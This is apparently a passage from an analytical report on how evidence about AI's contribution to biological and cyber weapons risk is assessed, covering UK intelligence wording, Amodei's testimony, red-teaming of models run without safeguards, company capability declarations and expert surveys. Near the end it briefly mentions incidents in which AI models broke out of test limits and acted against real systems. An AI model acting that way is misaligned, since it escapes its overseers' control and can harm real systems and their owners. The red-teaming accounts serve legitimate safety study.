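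The same writers cautioned that contest results are a poor guide to real attacks. One system placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. They found no report of an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. They thought AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, but judged its contribution to data theft limited. They did not quantify either judgment.

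It remained uncertain whether AI had made cyberattacks more severe or more common overall. A rise in recorded attacks might be due to AI or to better detection.

This account also became outdated quickly. By December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The February description of AI systems' limits applies to the models of 2025.

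### The UK's assessments of the cyber threat

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. NCSC analysts combine secret intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, and they consult experts in government and industry. They publish very little of the evidence behind their conclusions, so readers have to rely heavily on how the conclusions are worded.

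#### Turning words into probabilities

Analysts can agree on the wording of an estimate while disagreeing about the risk. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, senior analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, also warn that the language used to express uncertainty can cause confusion.

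British analysts now use a probability yardstick, a fixed list of terms with a range for each. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these approximate ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
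| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The government prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not come from numerical data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. It chose terms whose definitions match, as far as possible, how an average reader would understand them. But "realistic possibility" means a chance only a little below even, and a reader who skips the table could easily think it means only that something cannot be ruled out.

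A probability also doesn't show how good the evidence is. An analyst might call an event "likely" on the strength of several reliable sources or of one doubtful report. British analysts therefore use a second scale to rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. Critics of the similar American system argue that the two scales blur together. According to a paper from the US National Intelligence University, the same factors affect both, and agencies define confidence levels differently. The NCSC's public assessments of 2024 and 2025 give no confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell which judgements rest on solid evidence.

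#### The 2024 assessment

In January 2024 the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* looked two years ahead. Its main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". Most of the threat would come from better versions of existing methods. Advanced uses of AI were "highly likely" to be limited to attackers with good data, expertise and money, and "unlikely" to arrive before 2025.

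The analysts also estimated the uplift for three groups of attackers:

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
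| Malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC's separation of attackers into groups was a strength, because a single rating for all "attackers" would have hidden that novices gained most from help with deception and nothing from help with moving through a network. The scale is confusing, though, because it ranks plain "uplift" above "moderate uplift" and no entry has a number. For malicious software made by highly capable states, the table gives the probability of an uplift but not its size.

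The analysts assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI that transforms society, during the period, and said that this assumption needed regular review. The whole assessment was therefore a conditional forecast, but this was not clear from the main judgements alone.

#### The 2025 assessment

The NCSC published the next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" keep making parts of cyber intrusion more effective, and so make attacks more frequent and intense. It also judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more states and other groups the ability to break into systems. Unless defences improved quickly enough, it saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

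They expected the most significant development to be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. Attackers were already exploiting newly announced flaws within days, and AI would "almost certainly" shorten that time further. Advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely to 2027", so skilled people would still be needed.

The NCSC's analysts appear more certain than Bengio and colleagues, who considered AI's effect on the number of attacks unknown. This is partly because the NCSC was forecasting, while Bengio's team was trying to explain past trends. It is possible to expect AI to increase attacks without being able to prove that it caused a past increase. The NCSC may also have had secret evidence, but nobody outside government can check whether it settles the matter.

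The NCSC has since extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. In November 2026 it also warned that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, as reported in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). "Should be prepared" is not a term on the yardstick and gives no probability, since people should prepare for some events that have only a 5% chance of happening. The newspaper's "must expect", however, suggests that the attack is more likely than not.

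#### What outsiders can check

The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) sets rules for all British intelligence assessments. Analysts must keep a fully referenced version of each assessment for audit, explain how their judgements have changed and tell their customers, who are mainly officials, about significant unresolved disagreements between agencies. The public cannot see the references, count the sources behind a judgement or find out whether any analyst disagreed.

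Outsiders can still compare one edition with the next. In 2024 the NCSC expected research into software flaws to keep relying on human expertise in the near term. A year later it expected AI to have its most significant effect in this area. The NCSC says the 2025 assessment "builds on" the earlier one, but the assessment does not list which judgements changed or why. It also replaces the earlier assumption that there would be no breakthrough with a short warning that "technical surprise is likely".

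The standards also require judgements that events could prove wrong, with a stated probability and period. The NCSC's judgement that poor security will "almost certainly" give attackers more opportunities is close to a truism. Its judgement on fully automated attacks is much more useful because it could prove wrong, although the analysts did not define "advanced" or say whether "to 2027" includes that year. In the 2025 assessment, five of the six key judgements contain the words "almost certainly", while the judgement on automation, which is more likely to prove wrong, appears only in the body of the text.

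As with Gladstone's poll, a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, so one fully automated attack would not prove the analysts wrong to have called it "unlikely". A fair test would compare many judgements with what happened. If an agency calls 50 events "highly likely", between 40 and 45 of them should happen. If only 30 do, the analysts are overconfident, even if they have good secret sources.

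### How much weight an agreed text deserves

Committee members can agree on a statement because they share a belief or because it was carefully drafted so that all of them could accept it. Suppose five members privately put the chance of some dangerous capability arriving within two years at 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The strongest statements all five could accept are that the chance is at least 5% and that it is at most 60%, and readers couldn't tell from either that the median estimate is 20%. The members could also write that the capability "may" arrive, since all five believe that.

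A yardstick limits this vagueness but does not show how much the analysts disagree. Ten analysts who all say 45% would report a "realistic possibility", and a group in which five say 10% and five say 80% might report the same, since their mean is also 45%. An official might reasonably treat these cases differently, because half of the second group expects the event and may know something the others don't. A committee could easily show such disagreement by asking its members for private estimates before they start drafting and publishing the anonymous answers next to the agreed text.

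Discussion lets experts correct each other, which they cannot do if their estimates are only collected privately in a table. A virologist can tell a computer scientist that a step which looks easy on paper usually fails, and the computer scientist can correct the virologist's outdated idea of what models do. If their views then converge, the narrower range reflects better information. Outside reviewers can also catch errors that a like-minded committee misses. When the estimates, drafts and comments all stay private, readers cannot see either benefit and have to trust the process.

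Delay is harder to avoid, since appointing members, hearing evidence and reviewing drafts all take time. The National Academies did explain that their finding on viruses depended on missing data, so readers could tell what new evidence would overturn it. The NCSC can publish more often, but its 2024 and 2025 assessments name no AI models, so readers can't easily tell which systems its analysts had in mind. All of these processes may also be too slow. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said of AI's effect on cyber capabilities that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

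Agreement between reports can also make the evidence look broader than it is. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel published a preliminary report on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that governments need evidence to regulate AI well but may be too late if they wait for conclusive proof. Bengio's team had described much the same "evidence dilemma" five months earlier, and Bengio co-chairs the UN panel. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites both reports in a single note. Anyone who counts these as three separate warnings is partly counting the same people more than once. The overlap doesn't make the warning wrong, and some overlap is inevitable because the field has so few experts.

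The best argument for committees is that they have to weigh conflicting results together. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) counts 1,451 references in the second International AI Safety Report. From these, someone arguing one side could cite only the test in which o3 beat 94% of virology experts, or only the early studies that found no uplift. Bengio's team had to cover both in the same chapter and explain how both could be true.

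## Testimony, open letters and company declarations

Readers of a committee report or an intelligence assessment can rarely tell who believes what. Executives, scientists and companies also make statements under their own names, so readers can check what the speakers know and what they stand to gain, but the evidence behind these statements often stays private. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the US Senate in July 2023, and Gladstone AI relied partly on his testimony to support its opening claim about weapons.

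### Amodei's forecast to the Senate

Amodei appeared before a Judiciary subcommittee alongside AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described bias and loss of privacy as risks that already existed, and threats to humanity as a whole as further off. He was most worried that in two to three years people might misuse much better AI systems to cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biology.

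In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that some steps in causing biological harm required expertise that people could not get from Google or textbooks. Anthropic and outside biosecurity specialists had found that the models of the time could supply some of this expertise, but "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from this to "a substantial risk" that models would be able to supply all of it by 2025 or 2026 if developers did not add safeguards.

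Amodei did not put a number on "substantial", but he gave growth rates for the three things he thought determined a model's power. The number of chips used in training was growing two- to fivefold a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together these rates imply a six- to twentyfold increase a year, or 30-fold to 8,000-fold over two to three years. Amodei offered no formula for converting growth in these inputs into knowledge of biology, so that part of the forecast rested on his judgement and an unpublished study.

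The forecast also became starker as people repeated it. Amodei wrote that, if safeguards were missing, AI could widen the range of people with the "technical capability" for a large attack. In his oral statement, reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he left that condition out of the corresponding sentence and spoke of "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had already told the hearing that witnesses put some of the worst biological dangers two years away, and that they might be closer.

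#### The work behind the testimony

The next day Anthropic published a short account of the study, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Over six months, leading biosecurity specialists had spent more than 150 hours questioning a model without its usual safeguards. In most areas the model rarely gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, but in some it did so more often, and larger models did better. Anthropic thought a model could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and make some new tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". The company withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive.

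The specialists came from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. In a *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), Casagrande later told a Senate forum that his team had written several dozen questions covering every stage of a weapons effort. They asked each question at least ten times, because a model's answers vary, and the models answered almost all of them correctly at least once. The team also put more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, to versions that imitated models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. This difference is the best public support for Amodei's extrapolation, but it shows only a trend in answering questions.

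Casagrande acknowledged that nobody had yet run an experiment large enough to measure how much models helped people compared with ordinary tools. In a small, preliminary trial by the research organisation RAND and Gryphon, teams with a model planned the operational side of an imaginary attack significantly better than teams with only the internet. They did no better on the scientific side, the subject of Amodei's forecast.

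Officials saw more of the evidence than the public did. Amodei offered senators private briefings and said that every official who had already received one found the results "disquieting". Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Casagrande took a box of test tubes onto the White House grounds. The tubes held the unassembled ingredients for a dangerous pathogen, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), helped to create what appears to be the same demonstration. It was a striking way to show that a model could give correct instructions, but it provided little evidence about uplift, because Esvelt could recognise a correct answer and a novice often could not.

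### The 2026 letter on DNA screening

By June 2026, the two to three years Amodei had given were nearly over, and he signed a more cautious statement, the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, helped to organise the letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, as did Meta's chief AI officer.

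The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They called the evidence on what this means for present threats "genuinely mixed", but saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers that have held attackers back "will meaningfully erode". These statements do not imply that models can already supply all the knowledge attackers lack.

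The letter's signatories asked Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and makers of the machines that produce them, to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify customers and keep records. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. The letter's organisers and signatories stressed that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", since biologists had recognised the weakness decades earlier. Screening makes materials harder to acquire whether or not the buyer used AI to learn what to order. Williams (2026), in *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*, notes that a bill already before Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would impose similar duties.

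Going by their listed roles, 20 of the 69 original signatories came from AI and technology, 19 from the life sciences, 15 from policy, law and philanthropy, and 10 from companies that make DNA or provide laboratory services. The other five were former security or biodefence officials. More than 50 people signed later, many of them academic biologists. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, called the first group "69 AI and national security leaders", which leaves out most of the signatories best placed to judge the biology.

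The range of signatories is good evidence that screening has wide support, but weaker evidence about AI, because people could sign for different reasons. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed the same text as Amodei. Others went further than the text. Wormuth, a former Army secretary who now runs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explained her signature by writing that AI and DNA synthesis together "can meaningfully lower the barrier to misuse". According to the headline on Williams's article, technology leaders say that AI-made bioweapons are getting too easy to make, but that claim is not in the letter.

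### How companies reach a formal declaration

Companies also make declarations about individual models, which have practical consequences. The company first sets a threshold in its safety framework. Outside specialists then test a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Staff compare the specialists' findings, benchmark scores and trial results with the threshold, and the company decides whether it can rule out that the model has crossed it.

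Anthropic requires stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. It first applied this rule in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned significant help with CBRN weapons for people with a basic technical education. When Anthropic assessed the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a few months earlier, its outside experts disagreed about the danger, and even the best attack plan from a participant with AI contained mistakes that would have made it fail. With Opus 4, the planning trial showed a large benefit. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and said it had not determined whether the model needed the stronger protections.

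OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its new agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as meaningful help for a novice to create severe biological harm (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). It had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could provide such help, but it reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the safeguards. OpenAI used nearly the same wording about GPT-5.

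Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with the agent and then filled in a survey. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a ten-point scale. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, although OpenAI's threshold is about novices. They found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months, but worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. Separately, two virologists from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio questioned the agent for about ten hours and found it better than earlier models at handling long, multi-part requests.

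#### Why "cannot rule out" is not "has shown"

These declarations reverse the usual burden of proof. Suppose a company goes without extra safeguards only if it is at least 95% sure that a model is below the threshold. Its staff cannot rule out that the model is above the threshold whether they put the chance at 10% or 90%, and the public declaration could be the same in both cases.

Small tests make it hard to rule anything out. If eight novices try a task with a model's help, all eight would fail about one time in twenty even if the true success rate were 31%. To exclude a success rate of 1% with the same confidence, a company would need about 300 novices to try the task and all of them to fail. It is sensible for the company to take precautions in the meantime, but journalists are mistaken if they report that it has "found" its model can help build a weapon.

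#### The declarations of 2026

Anthropic's recent models have brought a second threshold into play, and here the company has had to defend a reassuring answer.

| Date | Model | Help in question | Company's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons, for people with basic technical training | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Severe biological harm, for novices | No definitive evidence, but took precautions |
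| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Novel chemical or biological weapons, for well-resourced teams | Threshold not crossed, but less clear than before |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | Threshold not crossed |

In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help significantly with known weapons. This is a decision about safeguards and does not mean that anyone has shown a novice building a weapon. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, but thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the same month, Anthropic judged that a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

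The September judgement of "not crossed" needs stronger evidence than "cannot rule out" would, because a mistake would leave a danger without the protections meant for it rather than lead to unnecessary safeguards. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which outside reviewers posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticises the evidence. The company relied heavily on time-consuming, subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. On one computer-based biology task, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with a larger budget.

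The companies also write and revise the thresholds themselves. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the company promised in 2023 to define the fourth level of its safety scale before any model reached the third. Anthropic had not publicly done so when it put Claude Opus 4 on the third level, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. In February 2026 Anthropic changed the policy again. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of a later system card, the company now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This may suit the evidence better, since capability rises gradually, but it will make it harder for outsiders to say that the company has broken its own rule.

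### The sceptics' case: information is not what stops attackers

Some scientists who study biological weapons think these tests focus on the wrong obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), she argues that each stage requires different, highly trained people, including specialists in the exact pathogen. Much of their knowledge is tacit and comes from laboratory work, which matters particularly in biology because the raw material is so fragile. She thinks AI may one day do some of the specialists' work, but not replace this hands-on experience.

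She also says people who make such forecasts tend to project a technology forward in a straight line and forget the difficulties its users face. Amodei had told the Senate four months earlier that his forecast was "a straightforward extrapolation".

Production and delivery are also difficult. If AI proposed thousands of new pathogens, a group would still have to find out in a laboratory which of them could exist and remain stable, then spread the result without ruining it. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security adds that nobody could predict how a new pathogen would behave among people. Virologists cannot reliably do this even for new strains of the virus that causes COVID-19, which has been studied worldwide. More designs do not solve these problems, and may only give the laboratory more failures to work through.

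The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina made a related point three years later in *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026). Viruses tend to be either very lethal or very contagious, and this trade-off is hard, though not impossible, to overcome. She accepts that AI speeds up reading, design and experiment planning, but growing and handling pathogens is still physical work, which she expects to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), the Japanese version of an article by Jessica Hamzelou, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing protections sufficient.

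This argument is strong, but it does not settle the matter. Suppose a group has a 30% chance of planning an attack correctly, a 2% chance of then producing the weapon and a 10% chance of then delivering it, which gives an overall chance of 0.06%. If AI raises the first figure to 90% and changes nothing else, the overall chance becomes 0.18%. A sceptic can fairly say that the attack will still almost certainly fail, but someone worried about a catastrophe can reply that the risk has tripled.

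Some of the companies' own evidence supports the sceptics. OpenAI's seven experts thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial and saw no benefit from AI, and the larger trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant gain either. AI specialists and security practitioners disagree about how much the difficulty of producing weapons limits attackers (see the next section).

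### The reply: AI can coach, and the barrier may fall

In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic responded to sceptics by arguing that an AI assistant, unlike a website, can discuss problems with an unfamiliar procedure as they happen. Casagrande's team saw an early sign of this in 2023, when a former postdoctoral researcher judged that models could troubleshoot common problems with a virus at a postdoctoral level. Anthropic added that some material obstacles are also shrinking because laboratory kits have become more standardised and synthetic DNA cheaper.

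The disagreement is partly about what tacit knowledge includes. Some of it is unwritten advice, such as a step that people in every laboratory know but no published procedure mentions. A model can pass this on if it has learned it from discussions or can work it out. But a person has to acquire dexterity and a trained eye through practice, even with a good coach. OpenAI tests models on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge in biology. Every model it tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile of PhD experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge that is closer to advice than to dexterity, so these scores do not refute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

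In a 2024 Anthropic trial, eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory tasks whether or not they had AI. The company concluded that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many people think, though the tasks were easy and the sample was very small. If the conclusion is right, it complicates the companies' warnings, because novices who manage well without AI make the baseline risk higher but leave less room for AI to increase it.

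The reply is most persuasive about the future. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from programmes that had no AI, and she and Montague were speaking in 2023, when models were far weaker. In Owens (2026), *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, RAND's Steph Guerra says "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", while her team studies how AI agents could reduce the expertise that biological work requires. If agents can eventually operate automated laboratories reliably, less of the work will depend on a person's manual skill. So even if the sceptics are right about today's attackers, they could be wrong about attackers a few years from now.

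There is also some new evidence about intent. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for worrying biological work, one of them possibly linked to a state or military research group, and said it had closed the accounts. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that in at least one case the company could not tell whether the researchers meant any harm. The cases show that people ask for help with such work, which the sceptics never denied. Jetelina points out that in all of them people got faster access to knowledge but still had the physical work to do.

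### Commercial interest in both directions

AI companies might exaggerate the danger because a model that could help build a weapon sounds like a powerful product. Jetelina wondered in September 2026 whether the latest warnings were a ploy to raise a company's value before it sold shares to the public, and guessed that the truth lay "somewhere in the middle".

Regulation can also favour the companies that ask for it. Amodei told the Senate that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. He also warned that attackers could repurpose powerful open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's paid ones. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said he had no doubt that AI would be good for the companies but was less sure it would be good for the American people. The 2026 letter's proposal would burden its most famous signatories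 even less, because the duty to screen orders would fall mainly on DNA suppliers and equipment makers. Suppliers that already screen voluntarily would benefit, since their cheaper rivals would have to screen too.

Declaring a model dangerous costs a company money, so a company that wanted only to look powerful could choose a cheaper way. Safeguards use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests from paying scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after complaints about such blocks, Anthropic changed the safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. It kept restrictions on sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says that the company responded to customers' feedback on both safeguards and price. Anthropic still sells one model in two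 forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but biomedical organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

The 85% cut is hard to interpret from outside. The original filter may have been far too broad, in which case Anthropic lost little protection by narrowing it, or customers' complaints may have persuaded the company to accept more risk. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how many dangerous requests each version of the filter misses.

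Companies therefore have commercial reasons both to exaggerate risks and to understate them. Readers have reason to discount a dramatic warning in a speech as marketing, especially if it asks for rules the speaker's company could easily meet. They have just as much reason to doubt a finding that a valuable new model has not crossed a threshold, because the opposite finding could delay the launch or restrict sales.

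The outside experts also have some stake in the debate. Anthropic hired Gryphon, and Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Consultants may want more work from a client, and a biosecurity firm benefits when people worry about biosecurity. But Casagrande volunteered the main weakness in his own evidence, and Esvelt publicly criticises what his former clients' models reveal. Sceptical scientists can have a stake too, since strict filters may block their research.

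An independent assessor who sees a company's private evidence can check its claims, whatever the company's motives. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for some risks, but the LessWrong reviewers found no sign that it did so for chemical and biological weapons, where the company relied most on its own judgement.

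## Surveys of security practitioners and AI specialists

Surveys can count the experts who disagree, while open letters list only the people who signed. Two teams asked experts about the risks of AI, including weapons, and published the results in 2026. One team surveyed people who work in US national security, and the other surveyed specialists in AI risks. Both teams report exact percentages, but no more than 84 people answered any of their detailed questions about weapons.

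### The Institute for Security and Technology's survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the project. IST drafted the questions between January and March 2026 with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the four authors work. It sent 350 invitations and collected answers from 30 April to 15 July. Sixteen participants answered in an interview and the rest online. IST offered each participant $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes, and it promised not to name anyone so that serving officials could answer freely.

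About 87% of the respondents were serving or had served in government, typically for ten years, and they included retired generals and former under secretaries. Only 15% listed CBRN among their main areas of expertise and 16% listed cybersecurity, compared with 55% for technology or technology policy.

All respondents ranked the threats that AI poses to US national security, and 72% put "adversarial misuse" in their top three, followed by automated disinformation at 51%. The survey's examples of adversarial misuse were biological and cyber weapons, so the 72% figure doesn't separate concern about one from concern about the other. The ranking also doesn't measure how large respondents thought each threat was, because someone who considers all of them minor can still pick three.

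IST asked respondents to estimate the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The question covered every way AI might do this, not just through weapons, and included systems that escape human control. 26% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. Most gave a lower figure, often between 1% and 5%.

#### Biological and chemical weapons

The detailed questions about weapons were optional, and respondents answered the parts that matched their expertise. The part on chemical and biological weapons drew 25 people, mostly CBRN specialists. (A later section covers the part on nuclear weapons.) The percentages look less solid once they are turned back into people:

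| Subject | Answers | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the risk of bioweapons development | 33% said AI already raises it meaningfully, 37% said it will within two to three years | 8 and 9 |
| Balance between attack and defence | 52% said AI favours attack, 24% saw a rough balance, 12% said it favours defence, 12% were unsure | 13, 6, 3 and 3 |
| AI and the misuse of biology | 64% were very or extremely concerned | 16 |
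| AI and the misuse of chemistry | 41% were very or extremely concerned | 10 |

Neither 33% nor 41% is a possible share of 25 people, so at least one person must have skipped some of these questions.

The finding that 70% see a present or near-term risk comes from the first row. Just under half of that group thought AI had already raised the risk, and the rest expected it to do so by 2029. Another 12% thought AI was unlikely ever to raise it. The question included no threshold for a meaningful increase, so one respondent might have had in mind a few more people who could attempt an attack, and another a much higher chance that an attempt would succeed.

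Respondents who said AI favours attack were agreeing that barriers to an attack are falling faster than defences are improving. A specialist who thinks biological weapons remain extremely hard to make could still choose that answer if they also think the difficulty is shrinking and defences are not improving. Several respondents commented that governments invest too little in defence. When asked which single use of AI would do most to reduce the threat, nine of the 25 chose watching for outbreaks and giving early warning, five chose screening orders for synthetic DNA, and five chose faster development of vaccines and other countermeasures.

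Respondents worried more about biology than about chemistry (64% versus 41%). One explained that "biology replicates and expands": unlike a chemical weapon, an infection can spread beyond the people it first reaches. The same small group answered both questions, so a general tendency to worry cannot explain the gap, but the gap amounts to only about six people.

#### Design or production

In written comments, security practitioners disagreed about the sceptics' argument that a lack of information is not what stops attackers. Most commenters accepted that AI can already design the genomes of pathogens, including some not found in nature, but they disagreed about how much this matters. One respondent called the design of custom pathogens "neat and exciting and scary" but much less important than the ability to grow, store and spread them. Another warned against reading "today's limits into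 tomorrow's capabilities", since the technology is improving so quickly.

The experts also disagreed about who posed the main threat. Some named small groups outside any government, and others state programmes, which have the scale to turn a pathogen into a weapon. This disagreement is probably connected to the one over whether the main obstacle is production or knowledge. If it is production, a new design is most useful to a state that already has laboratories and trained staff. If it is knowing what to do, a small group gains more, because it has no specialists to ask.

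Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say how many people took each side. They used language models to find themes in the comments, and team members then read the full text to check and refine the results. They write that "many" respondents insisted design was the easy part, but with at most 25 people commenting, "many" could mean six or fifteen. Another multiple-choice question asking which stage of a weapons effort AI helps with most would have given a count.

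#### Cyberattacks

Forty-two people answered the part on cybersecurity. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as mostly cybersecurity experts, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% who listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it amounts to about 18 people, so more than half of the 42 came from other fields.

This group was close to unanimous about one danger. Some 90%, or about 38 people, rated AI-assisted exploit discovery a critical or high risk, and 52% chose "critical". The term means finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. Other uses of AI worried them less:

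| Use of AI | Rated a critical risk |
|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 52% |
| Deceiving people into giving access | 35% |
| Researching targets | 25% |
| New attack techniques | 23% |
| Analysing content to automate threats | 10% |

The published results do not attach a probability or amount of damage to "critical", so the ratings only rank the dangers.

The biology questions were largely about what AI may soon make possible, but the cybersecurity group also judged what AI agents could already do. About 92% thought agents could find software flaws on their own, and 82% thought they could match human experts at particular tasks. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, about halfway through the survey, so people who answered in May were judging different systems from those who answered in July.

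Of the respondents, 57% expected AI to shift the balance towards attackers, but 88% expected it to significantly improve or transform cyber defence. These views are compatible if attackers benefit sooner. Respondents' top three challenges included the speed of attacks (70%), the lower barrier for unskilled attackers (68%) and the number of attacks (57%).

Respondents' comments suggest that much of the danger comes from existing security weaknesses. One respondent thought AI would be very efficient at finding gaps that most organisations already have, but did not expect it to "break security". Another thought the highest-risk targets were water systems, rural power suppliers and town services with little money for security, rather than large companies. On this view, the harm from a given AI model depends heavily on how well potential victims maintain their systems.

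Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss these results alongside several incidents in which AI models broke out of test limits and acted against real systems. The comparison is reasonable, but the incidents did not influence the survey answers. OpenAI published its account of the best-known case on 21 July, six days after the survey closed.

### How far the answers represent the profession

Of 25 specialists, 13 (52%) thought AI favours attack with biological and chemical weapons. If one of those 13 had instead seen a rough balance, the share would have been 48%, less than a majority.

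Chance would matter even if IST had picked its 25 respondents at random from a large profession. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives the range of true shares that fit a sample result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

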